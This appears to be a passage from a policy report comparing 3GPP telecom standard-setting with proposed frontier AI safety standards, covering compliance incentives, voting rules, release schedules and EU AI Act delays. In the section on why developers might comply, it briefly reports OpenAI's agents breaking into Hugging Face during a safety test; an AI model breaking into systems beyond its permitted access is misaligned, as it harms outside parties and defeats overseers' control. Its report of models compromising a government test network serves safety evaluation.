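The same calculation gives a rough idea of how strongly existing laws deter violations. At 25 percent detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation becomes an expected fine of $250,000, which by itself would deter only violations worth less than that to the company. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so the expected fine at the same detection rate is 0.75 percent, or €75 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Such a company takes in about €830 million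 a month. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's revenue by a tenth, the company would gain about €83 million, slightly more than the expected fine.

In a similar calculation for India's data protection law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts damage to a company's reputation as well as the fine. Its illustrative figures are 100 million rupees a year to comply, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Complying is worthwhile if the chance of a breach that the regulator catches and punishes is at least 2.9 percent. The fines are large enough on these figures, so the weak point is a regulator with too few staff to find violations. Frontier AI may be harder to police because the cost of complying is less predictable. Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than the testing.

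### The theory of two kinds of standard

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, based a theory of standards on the difference between these games. An externality is an effect on others that a party causes but does not pay for. Network externalities, such as the benefit each new phone user brings to existing users, produce coordination problems like the choice between A and B. Ordinary externalities, such as pollution, produce prisoner's dilemmas. Abbott and Snidal argued that the two call for different mixes of private and public governance.

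In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi apply this theory to AI. They note comparatively little demand for standards that connect different companies' models, because the models do not need to work together. Most effort has gone into standards for safety and ethics, and into standards that help companies operate under different countries' rules. Companies write compatibility standards with little prompting, but standards on harm to others typically need support from the law, reputation or commercial pressure.

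Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, and their findings fit the theory fairly well. Adoption of international AI standards was generally low, although companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization. Some interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These companies had little time to learn the procedures and, unlike firms that build internet equipment, no technical need for the standards. But the prisoner's dilemma is only part of the explanation. Interviewees also complained of too many overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and governments, and a company can't reasonably be expected to follow them all.

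AI standards are often looser than 3GPP's. Nokia's article *Standards are key in the fragmented landscape of AI regulations*, co-written by the company's head of standards, distinguishes AI governance standards from the technical standards of bodies like 3GPP. Governance standards offer guidance on matters such as terminology and management. A firm's failure to follow guidance is harder to detect than a phone that uses the wrong channel code.

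Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments usually have to bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce what they agreed. AI developers would have to do the same. A test for biological-weapons risks might suit one company's methods and burden another's, so they would first fight over which test to use. Once they agreed, each would be tempted to skip it. Telecom firms also have to bargain over standards, but they avoid most of the enforcement problem because their products need to work together.

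### Reasons developers might comply anyway

The payoffs in the safety table may be too pessimistic. AI developers share a reputation, and a serious accident at one company could bring lawsuits and harsh laws for all of them. Customers may ask for proof of safety, and insurers may charge careless developers more. The Straits Times connected the plan for SAFA to rising public fear of AI. 李 also mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source code. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went beyond testing standards and proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fellow executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea.

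Shared danger may not be enough to make firms comply. Suppose each firm that skips testing creates an expected accident loss of *c* for itself and the same loss for its rival. If the rival complies, a firm gets 3 by complying and 4 − *c* by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets 1 − *c* by complying and 2 − 2*c* by skipping. Either way, it complies only when *c* is greater than 1, and the loss it causes its rival doesn't affect the decision. A developer that fears a rival's accident therefore has a strong reason to want rules for the rival, but only the danger its own models pose to itself gives it a reason to restrain itself.

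Developers' recent conduct looks much like this. In its original safety framework, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

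Under the clause on rivals that OpenAI adopted in 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company could adjust its requirements only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would make that judgment itself, while a competitor was gaining on it.

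Liability, insurance and customers' demands are more promising in principle, because they can penalize careless firms specifically. But each works less well when the harm is catastrophic. A court cannot collect more than a company is worth, so a developer's potential loss stops growing once the damage exceeds that amount. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will charge them all much the same premium. Customers care most about failures that hurt them, such as wrong answers or leaked data, so a bank has less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

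Developers face each other again with every new model, which gives them another reason to comply. Fearon discusses how governments can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against cheating. Suppose each firm in the safety table complies until the other skips, and always skips after that. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so it will comply if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. That condition is easy for an ordinary business to meet, but it may be hard for a company that expects the next model to give it a decisive lead. Fearon adds that a long future makes parties bargain harder over the terms, because those terms will bind them for longer.

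Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when fear of a shared disaster would be enough by itself to make rival firms hold back. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low and restrain themselves if it is high, in which case a firm in the lead eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can persist.

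In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Slowing down together then pays more than racing together if the yearly risk exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow if both firms race. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing raises profits by 4 percent a year, the threshold is 2 percent a year, and it rises if profits grow faster.

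Firms can restrain themselves without a government if they believe the danger to their own business is large enough and they can see what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms conceal new capabilities until deployment, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival responded.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that people also respond to their rivals. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step along a track, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers expected more caution where the maximum was higher, but found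 no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did, and falling behind also tended to encourage it.

These last findings come from exploratory analysis of 338 people, and companies with lawyers and boards may behave differently. Still, the findings suggest that when a firm sees its rival getting away with a violation, a larger penalty may achieve less than the *q* × *P* rule predicts.

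### What could replace the need to connect

A law that allows firms to sell only models that comply comes closest to the incentive in telecom. If a firm that skips testing cannot sell, its payoff in the safety table is 0, so it does better by complying whatever its rival does. A review before release, such as the MONITOR Act would require, also makes skipped testing more likely to be detected, because the developer has to submit the model to the regulator.

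Even weaker laws have had some effect. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. However, OpenAI says its existing Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the new document is evidence that the company takes the laws seriously, but weaker evidence that they have changed its practices.

Governments have imposed technical standards before, as when the US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the country's switch from analog to digital television. Farrell and Simcoe warn that officials may lack the expertise to choose well, may come under the influence of the firms they regulate, and may lock an industry into the standard they picked. Lock-in is a serious problem for AI because a test written into law could be obsolete within a few model releases. A rule that covers only sales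 also misses models that a developer keeps for its own research. The draft SAFE AI Act addresses this by covering internal use as well.

Large customers can impose standards without a new law. Wal-Mart played an important role in standardizing radio-frequency identification chips, which track goods, by committing to a particular specification. The US government encourages its agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, so their contracts could require the frontier AI standard that INCITS is now preparing. A developer that wanted federal business would then have a commercial reason to follow it.

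But Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI has an equivalent of Wal-Mart, because developers sell the same model to many industries and few buyers are big enough to dictate terms. Their interviewees also worried that a model's certificate might soon lose its value, since models keep changing. Certifying the developer's organization might work better. A developer can also escape procurement requirements by giving up the contract, whereas a manufacturer that gave up 3GPP compatibility would lose nearly all its customers at once.

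Cloud and chip suppliers might have more leverage, since no developer can train a frontier model without computing power. Farrell and Simcoe describe how companies that control a platform set rules for everyone who uses it, as AT&T once did for equipment connected to the US telephone network and Apple does for iPhone apps. A cloud company could likewise refuse to serve a developer that did not meet a safety requirement. It could refuse before training began, so the requirement would also affect models the developer never intended to sell.

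But the suppliers would face their own prisoner's dilemma. A cloud company that enforced the terms would lose business to one that did not, and an agreement to enforce them together could violate competition law. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also develop frontier models, so rivals would have reason to distrust their judgment about who was safe enough to serve. Chip makers have less of a conflict of interest, but Nvidia's chief executive opposed the White House plan. A government that wanted safety terms in chip contracts would probably have to require them.

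## Consensus rules and voting

Firms that want a shared standard still have to agree on which one. 3GPP's committees seek consensus first, and if they fail, the chair can call a formal vote. Votes are rare, but the voting rules influence negotiations anyway because members can roughly predict who would win.

### From objection to vote

A 3GPP delegate can object to a proposal by raising a hand. According to *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015), the proposer must then work with the objector and bring back a revised version, which can take several rounds. The paper covers 301,316 contributions, the documents that members submit to meetings, from 2005 to 2013. Working groups approved 27 percent, asked for revisions to 24 percent, and took note of 21 percent without making a decision. They never got to 15 percent, usually because time ran out. Only 7 percent were rejected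 or withdrawn.

Some groups found even the word "rejected" unacceptable, so 3GPP replaced it with "not pursued", according to *Two ways of deciding*, part of an online course on standards procedure. When a group decides by email, silence counts as agreement.

Under 3GPP's Working Procedures, a chair can use informal methods such as a show of hands to help a group reach consensus. If the group still can't agree, the chair may call a vote. A proposal passes if at least 71 percent of the votes cast are in favor. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, so 71 votes to 29 is enough even if another 50 members abstain.

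The chair must phrase each question so that a "yes" vote approves something. To choose between options A and B, the group votes on one first and turns to the other only if the first fails. The chair picks the order, which can decide the result. Suppose 75 percent of members find A acceptable and 80 percent find B acceptable. If they vote for any option they find acceptable, whichever comes first wins. If neither option reaches the 71 percent needed to pass, the group has no decision.

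Each voting member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries and through different regional bodies. Since February 2024, 3GPP has limited each corporate group to eight votes through any one regional body and 16 in total. A group that casts all 16 votes against a proposal can still block it alone if members cast 55 votes or fewer altogether.

When a clear majority favors a proposal and a small minority keeps objecting, the chair can declare a working agreement, and work continues on the majority's terms. Opponents have until seven days before the next suitable meeting to challenge the agreement, and if nobody does, it stands. If someone challenges it and doesn't withdraw the challenge, the group holds a formal vote. If the agreement gets less than 71 percent of the vote, the group must reverse every change based on it and resume seeking consensus.

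A member can appeal a chair's ruling on a vote to the Project Co-ordination Group, but the ruling applies in the meantime. A member can also complain to the group if it believes a chair is biased. Members must exhaust these appeals before suing 3GPP or its officers over a decision. The Project Co-ordination Group also uses the 71 percent rule, with one vote for each of the seven regional bodies. If all seven vote, five can carry a decision and three can block one.

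### How often members vote

In the published version of the same study, Baron and Gupta (2018) included votes in their database of 3GPP's procedures, along with attendance, contributions and other records. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which also helped to fund the research center that hosts the data. Apart from elections, votes in 3GPP are unusual. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 ballots on technical questions or working agreements between March 2021 and May 2025, about four a year, and all the others were elections of chairs and vice chairs. By comparison, Baron and colleagues' figures imply more than 33,000 contributions a year.

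None of the 17 took place in the radio groups, even though those groups accounted for over half of all meeting hours in Baron and colleagues' data. 3GPP can also work for long periods without voting. Its rules on who could vote assumed that delegates attended in person, so the pandemic disrupted them. 3GPP changed the rules and paused formal votes, according to its magazine, 3GPP Highlights. The list has no technical ballot between late February 2022 and late May 2023, but the groups kept making decisions.

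Working agreements are a little more common. 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* lists 59 separate agreements from August 2011 to August 2024. Nobody challenged 37 of them, and 14 ended in a compromise or a withdrawn objection. Members voted on the remaining eight and overturned five.

One of those five was a set of radio changes that the RAN plenary approved in March 2019 over the sustained objection of two companies. In a formal vote, the changes failed to get 71 percent. Either other members had kept quiet about their doubts, or the two companies had many subsidiaries with votes, which 3GPP did not yet limit. Five out of eight gives a chair good reason to take a small group of objectors seriously, though it doesn't mean that chairs usually misjudge support, because opponents presumably challenge an agreement mostly when they expect to win.

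### Dividing the prize in 2016

The best-known dispute over 5G ended without a clear winner. In 2016 the radio engineers had to choose its error-correcting codes. Qualcomm and Samsung were among those backing LDPC codes, Huawei led support for polar codes, and others wanted to keep improving 4G's turbo codes. Each side had spent years on research, and companies whose codes were chosen could expect patent income and a head start in product design.

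At a meeting in Lisbon in October, the group chose LDPC codes for large blocks of user data. In Reno the following month, it extended LDPC to smaller data blocks and chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short instructions that phones and base stations use to manage a connection. There was a sound engineering case for using both, since LDPC decoders handle long blocks at high speed and polar codes work well on short messages, but a 5G phone therefore needs both decoders.

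In the earlier example of two firms choosing between technologies A and B, the winner got 3 and the loser 2. An equal split would give each firm 2.5, minus the cost of supporting both technologies. Both firms may well be better off with the split than with a long argument, depending on what the argument would cost them.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose each month of deadlock reduces each firm's payoff by 0.1 and the prize for winning is 1. A firm will then wait another month only if it sees at least a 10 percent chance that its rival will give in. In equilibrium, each firm gives in at a rate of about 10 percent a month, and the deadlock lasts five months on average. Together, the firms lose about 1 by waiting, which is as much as the prize. Each ends up with an average payoff of 2, compared with 2.5 if they had tossed a coin on the first day.

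Waiting can still be useful if it helps the better technology win. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) models a standoff in which each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from its adoption, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal tends to win. Whether this is better than an immediate random choice depends on how much harm the delay does. In the model, a neutral party could improve on both methods by breaking deadlocks, even if it knew nothing about the quality of the proposals. Reducing the firms' stake in winning also shortened the delay, and could give them more reason to improve their proposals beforehand.

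In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe looked for this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's work slowed considerably between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business and more participants came from companies. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit. To separate this from other causes, such as more complicated technology, he compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes only for information. Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards, where firms had something to fight over. The data are observational, but this comparison makes the explanation fairly convincing.

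When 3GPP is deadlocked, both sides lose sales of the new equipment, so both have a reason to settle. A developer that opposes an AI safety requirement would have no such reason, because it could keep releasing models that don't meet the requirement while the committee argues. It would lose nothing by waiting and might even benefit. The developers that want the requirement would then have to concede or act without the opposing developer.

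A deadline would help only if missing it hurt the firm holding out. For example, a regulator could announce that its own stricter test would apply if the industry had not agreed on a test by a certain date. An independent official with the power to choose between competing tests could also end a deadlock, as the neutral party does in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

### The 71 percent rule in a small body

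3GPP's threshold was written for large committees and gives odd results in small ones. With *n* votes cast, a proposal needs 0.71*n* in favor, rounded up to a whole number.

| Votes cast | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 |

SAFA hasn't settled its membership, but if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only voting members, each would have a veto, because two votes out of three is only 67 percent, which is below the threshold. With a fourth member, no single firm could block a proposal that the other three supported. But if one of the four abstained, the remaining three would have to be unanimous, and if two abstained, the other two could pass a rule on their own.

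These numbers affect how strict a requirement can be. Suppose three developers would accept at most two, four and eight weeks of testing before release, and each prefers any rule within its limit to no rule. The strictest rule they can pass is two weeks, the least willing member's limit. If a fourth developer joins with a limit of 12 weeks, three votes are enough and a four-week rule can pass. If the fourth developer's limit were one week instead, the original three could still pass their two-week rule.

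A body that admits reluctant developers to widen its coverage may have to accept weaker requirements. If a developer with a one-week limit joined the four whose limits are two, four, eight and 12 weeks, a rule would need four votes, and the strictest requirement that could pass would fall from four weeks back to two.

3GPP has adopted protective rules without everyone's consent. In 2012, after a long disagreement, members voted to confirm a limit on phone emissions that could interfere with narrowband radio systems on nearby frequencies. In 2014, a radio group agreed on power restrictions to protect public safety radio despite a sustained objection from Qualcomm, and nobody challenged the decision. So consensus rules do not always produce the weakest requirement proposed.

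But a company that loses such a vote still has to build phones that work on 3GPP networks, whereas a developer that lost a vote in SAFA could leave and keep selling its models. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Delimatsis, Kanevskaia and Verghese, 2019) lists leaving as one of three options for a dissatisfied member of a standards body, along with suing and working for change from inside. If a developer would lose little by leaving, the least willing one has something close to a veto whatever the threshold. The others can either weaken the rule to keep it in or follow a stricter rule while competing with a developer that isn't bound by it. Lowering the threshold from 71 percent to a simple majority wouldn't solve this, and might drive members out sooner.

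The IETF limits vetoes in another way. It has no formal membership, so it cannot determine who could vote, as Nottingham explains in a series of posts on internet standards. It works by "rough consensus", in which the chair judges whether the group has understood and answered each objection. Holding up a decision takes a good unanswered point, which one person can raise, rather than a large group that dislikes the decision. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum instead of raising their hands, so that nobody can treat the result as a count.

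An AI body could borrow this rule without the humming. A developer that objected to a test would have to show that it gave wrong results or that another test worked better. The body would need a chair whom the developers trusted and did not employ. Even then, the chair would struggle with an objection that a test caused too much delay. Engineers can check whether a code corrects errors, but they have no similar way to decide how many weeks of delay a reduction in risk is worth.

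### Can a safety requirement be split?

Some safety requirements can be divided between competing proposals, much as the channel codes were. If one developer has a better test for biological-weapons risks and another has a better test for cyberattacks, the standards body could adopt one from each. If the developers favor different tests for the same risk, the body could require both. Running both tests would cost more, just as a second decoder adds to the cost of every phone, but the compromise would be stricter than either developer's proposal.

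A telecom standard can include optional features without much harm, as long as equipment can still connect. But if a committee compromises by letting developers choose between two safety tests, each developer can pick the one its model is more likely to pass, which could make the requirement much less effective.

When members disagree about a number, the result depends on how they split the difference. In 2014 a 3GPP group that could not agree on a figure took the average of all the companies' proposals, then averaged that with the second least stringent proposal. Suppose five developers proposed testing periods of one, two, four, eight and 10 weeks. The average is five weeks and the second least stringent figure is two, so the same formula would give three and a half weeks. A test that short may miss a dangerous ability that usually takes six weeks to find. The formula would also reward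 a developer for exaggerating its position.

Postponement is another common compromise. In November 2019 a 3GPP group removed a function from Release 16 because work on a security solution for it had made no progress. Twelve companies supported the removal and two objected, so the group kept the function in Release 17 to leave time for a solution. The function had to wait until it could be made secure, but AI developers might get this order backwards, preferring to release the model on time and postpone the safety requirement.

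A decision on whether to release a dangerous model is harder to divide, but a developer can sometimes release a model to a few approved users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Limiting customers doesn't address the risk that someone will steal the model or that it will cause harm inside the company that built it. A halt in training is also hard to divide, because a developer that stops only half the time is still training the model.

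### Giving outsiders a vote

The obvious way to make a body of developers less dependent on its most reluctant member is to let other people vote, but the effect depends on how many seats they get. If four independent experts joined three developers, a 71 percent threshold would require five of the seven votes. The experts could then pass a rule with the support of one developer, while the developers would need two experts. To pass a rule that all three developers opposed, the experts would need eight seats, because seven votes out of 10 is only 70 percent.

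A standards body can also require separate majorities from different groups. Delimatsis and colleagues describe the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include antivirus vendors and laboratories that test antivirus software. A decision needs the votes of half the vendors and half the testers, so the vendors cannot outvote the testers even though they outnumber them.

Even so, NSS Labs, a testing company and member, sued the organization and three vendors in 2018, alleging that they had used a new testing standard to shut out laboratories that did not follow it. The US Justice Department also questioned how the organization balanced the interests involved. A similar rule for AI would give auditors half the power over a safety test, but auditors that depend on developers for business might be reluctant to use that power.

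ETSI has gone further and taken some votes away from companies. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, when the European Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies can vote on it. At least 71 percent of the weighted votes must be in favor. The think tank ECIPE (2023) called the EU's changes to the governance of its standards bodies "cracking a nut with a sledgehammer". It argued that if the Commission was worried about foreign companies' influence, it could have helped more European firms take part. This argument is reasonable for compatibility standards, where European firms need a workable result about as much as foreign ones do, but weaker for safety requirements, because developers from every country have a reason to want a lenient test.

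Public representatives would speak for the people who bear the risk, but a vote alone might not give them much influence. Consumer and environmental groups have had limited opportunities to affect ETSI's work. Public representatives would also need technical staff to judge whether a test was good, and more staff to write a better one. Without that staff, they could only approve or block what the developers had drafted.

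A standards body could also reverse the burden of the vote, so that a safety requirement drafted by independent experts would take effect unless 71 percent of members voted to strike it down. In a body of three developers, all three would have to oppose the requirement to stop it, whereas under 3GPP's rule any one of them could block it. The World Trade Organization uses a stronger version of this rule for trade disputes, where rulings take effect unless the members reject them by consensus. But appointments to its appeals body need consensus, and the United States has blocked them. Since December 2019 that body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing country can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

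Making governments ordinary voters in a body like this would be awkward, because a government with one vote in four could be outvoted by the companies it was supposed to regulate. An AI body could instead follow 3GPP, whose engineers implement the law but do not debate it. The law would require developers to test for biological-weapons risks, and the members would vote only on the method. They could still choose a method that every model would pass, so the regulator would need the power to reject it.

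## Release schedules and the speed of AI

3GPP's members agree on a timetable for each release years in advance. After each deadline the committees stop adding functions, and a company whose feature isn't ready has to wait for the next release. This limits how long members can usefully hold out against a compromise. The timetable also helps chip designers, who need to know when the specification will be stable enough to build from.

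### How 3GPP keeps to its dates

The manual that ETSI reissues for 3GPP lists three stages of work on a feature: requirements (stage 1), architecture (stage 2) and protocols (stage 3). For a headset service, stage 1 might set the longest acceptable delay. Stage 2 might decide which part of the network gives the headset's data priority, and stage 3 would define each bit of the message that requests priority.

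Each stage has its own freeze. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the 5G part of the release now in progress. Stage 1 froze in June 2025. Stage 2 was due to be at least 80 percent complete in June 2026 and fully complete in September, and stage 3 freezes in March 2027. The last freeze, in June 2027, covers the machine-readable code that engineers use to build software for sending and reading messages. 3GPP describes this as an 18-month release, but the first and last freezes are 24 months apart. To save time, the requirements group can start on one release while the protocol groups are finishing another.

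Following its manual, 3GPP normally moves unfinished features to the next release and keeps to the freeze date as far as possible. Its groups may postpone the freeze if so many important features are late that the release would contain little that was new. Test specifications can follow without delaying the rest.

After the freeze, a change request normally has to fix an error or ambiguity that causes trouble in a common case. Engineers call this the FASMO test, for "Frequent And Serious MisOperation". The groups don't accept purely editorial changes to a frozen release. If the same error appears in several releases, they approve matching corrections for all of them together. A plenary can add a function to a frozen specification only if it agrees by consensus that the case is exceptional.

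### Release 15 and the early version of 5G

Release 15, the first 5G release, put this system under pressure because some operators wanted 5G sooner than 3GPP had planned. In March 2017, 3GPP agreed to finish one version of the new radio standard about six months early. Phones using this "non-standalone" version would connect through a 4G network and use 5G radio for extra capacity, so operators could launch 5G before the new core network was ready.

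3GPP completed the early version in December 2017 and the standalone version in June 2018. A third batch covered other ways of combining 4G and 5G equipment. In December 2018, 3GPP delayed both that batch and Release 16 by three months. Operators in South Korea and the United States opened 5G networks for phones in April 2019, about 16 months after the early version was complete.

In October 2018, Verizon began selling 5G home internet based on its own specification rather than wait for equipment that followed 3GPP's. It later had to move those customers to 3GPP equipment. A large operator could therefore get ahead of the standard for a while, but only with equipment it would soon have to replace.

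3GPP plans to deliver the first 6G specifications in a "single drop" to avoid repeating the problems of phased development, according to StreamingMeme's *3GPP sets March 2029 for first 6G standards code freeze* (2026).

### The 6G timetable

The main dates for 6G come from the FirstNet Authority, the US agency that represents emergency services in 3GPP, and from two articles on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog. One covers the Release 21 schedule that 3GPP approved in June 2026, and the other, *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines*, gives the ITU's deadlines.

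| Date | Organization | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 3GPP | Stage 1 freeze; approval of the package of 6G and 5G work |
| October–November 2027 | ITU | World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai, where governments negotiate 6G frequencies |
| March 2028 | 3GPP | Checkpoint, with 80 percent of the stage 2 work due |
| June 2028 | 3GPP | Stage 2 freeze |
| December 2028 | 3GPP | Stage 3 freeze |
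| Early 2029 | ITU | Target date for proposed 6G radio technologies |
| March 2029 | 3GPP | Final freeze of the machine-readable code |
| Mid-2030 | ITU | Latest date for full specifications |

The final freeze will come more than four years after the RAN group approved its first 6G radio study in December 2024. Each radio working group has six quarters to write its part of the binding text.

Hard questions can remain unresolved even when there is a timetable. Operators had wanted a decision for over a year on how to move from 5G to 6G, including how much new networks would rely on existing equipment. At the June 2026 meeting, the RAN chair said that "no decisions were possible" and hoped for progress in September. Vodafone had submitted a paper warning that a good decision in September would require some hardware choices immediately.

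### An 18-month release for AI

Mobile companies can accept this pace because they mostly release new technology after the standard is written. No 6G phones are on sale ahead of the 6G specifications, for example. AI developers release models whether or not a standard exists, so a committee writing safety tests would start with models already on the market and finish when those models were out of date.

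Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if an AI standard took 18 months to write, the best score would rise by about 21 points in the meantime. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in May 2024 and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, also a difference of 21 points.

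Even that understates the gap, because a standard stays in force until the next one replaces it. If each new standard took 18 months to write and came out 18 months after the last, the assumptions behind the one in force would always be 18 to 36 months old. At Epoch AI's rate, that is a gap of 21 to 42 points.

A benchmark score doesn't measure danger directly. A model could gain 21 points without becoming any more useful to someone making a biological weapon, or become much more useful after a small gain. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests measure dangerous abilities more directly. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

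The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into every company. But if a committee had chosen the small network as its hardest test in April, that test would have been nearly useless by December. On Release 20's schedule, with 21 months between the stage 1 and stage 3 freezes, the committee would have finished the details in January 2028.

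Tests and passing scores go out of date fastest. Some other requirements would stay useful much longer. A duty to report serious incidents within a few days, or to let outside evaluators see a model before release, makes as much sense for a higher-scoring model as for a lower-scoring one.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has already tried to make an AI law depend on standards that did not yet exist. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the harmonised standards by August 2025, which would have given companies a year to prepare, but their committee missed that deadline.

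One difficulty was that the committee could not simply adopt existing international standards. Roberts and Ziosi note that Europe is adopting some of them, but that others were judged inadequate for the AI Act. The committee had to write replacements by consensus, on subjects where practice was still developing.

In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts already active in the work would finish the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its first national ballot, called the enquiry, could be published without the usual second vote.

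Critics objected that this weakened open participation and consensus, which gave the standards their authority. Small drafting groups would give many of the committee's experts less say in the text, and dropping the second vote would mean national bodies could no longer reject a final version that had changed since the enquiry. These objections are serious when a standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance. But the committee had already missed its deadline under the normal procedure, and companies' duties were due to start in less than a year.

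Lawmakers postponed the law's deadlines before the standards were ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a latest start date in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

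3GPP would have frozen the finished parts on time and left the rest for a later release. The EU postponed the duties themselves, by 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products. If a law can't start until its standards are ready, a company that dislikes the law has a reason to slow the standards down, which it can do by raising technical objections. The EU's delay alone doesn't show that any company did this, since writing new standards by consensus is slow anyway.

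As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. If the Commission had already drafted them, the original date might have been kept, and companies would have had a reason to help finish the standards before the Commission's version took effect.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models was much quicker because its drafters, though they consulted widely, did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. It took about ten months from September 2024, two months longer than planned. The trade-off is that the Code carries no legal presumption of compliance.

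### Leaving the frontier to someone else

Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should stop trying to keep up with the newest models. For their 50 interviews, they chose a mix of people who write standards, people who use them and people in competing organizations, because those who write standards tend to favor more of them. One interviewee remarked that to some, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO" (International Organization for Standardization).

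The interviews focused on how to make large language models fair. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and many of the existing standards on bias suit an earlier kind of AI. If a system accepts or rejects job applicants, an auditor can compare the acceptance rates of different groups. But a language model produces text on almost any subject, so there is no obvious rate to compare.

Bringing in new participants adds to the delay. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, which is as long as some standards take to write. Others said efforts to include more people had slowed the work because new members reopened questions the group had nearly settled. But these efforts matter for legitimacy, since civil society groups and poorer countries have few representatives.

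ISO and its partner organization IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organization write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi found that these procedures were still slow compared with AI development, and that the reduced scrutiny gave companies more opportunity to get their own preferences adopted.

They propose dividing the work. Traditional bodies would write standards on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, such as how a company should organize its risk management. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new model. An AI standard would need a second, more detailed document beneath it, unlike a standard for shipping containers, which can include every measurement a manufacturer needs.

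Fairness is an unusual test case, because people disagree about what it means and how to measure it, and discrimination law differs between countries. A committee might agree faster on whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. But fairness is also one of the more mature subjects in AI governance. If standards bodies struggle to keep up on fairness, they will probably struggle more with abilities that first appeared six months ago.

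This division is weak because most of the strictness would be in the detailed specifications. If the ISO standard requires "suitable tests for dangerous capabilities", a developer with a weak test can comply unless somebody else defines "suitable". If a group of leading developers defines it, ISO has handed the most important decision to the companies it was supposed to constrain. A government safety institute would be a better author of the specifications, if it had enough staff. Roberts and Ziosi found that such institutes seemed to have only weak links to the standards bodies so far.

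### A slow standard with fast amendments

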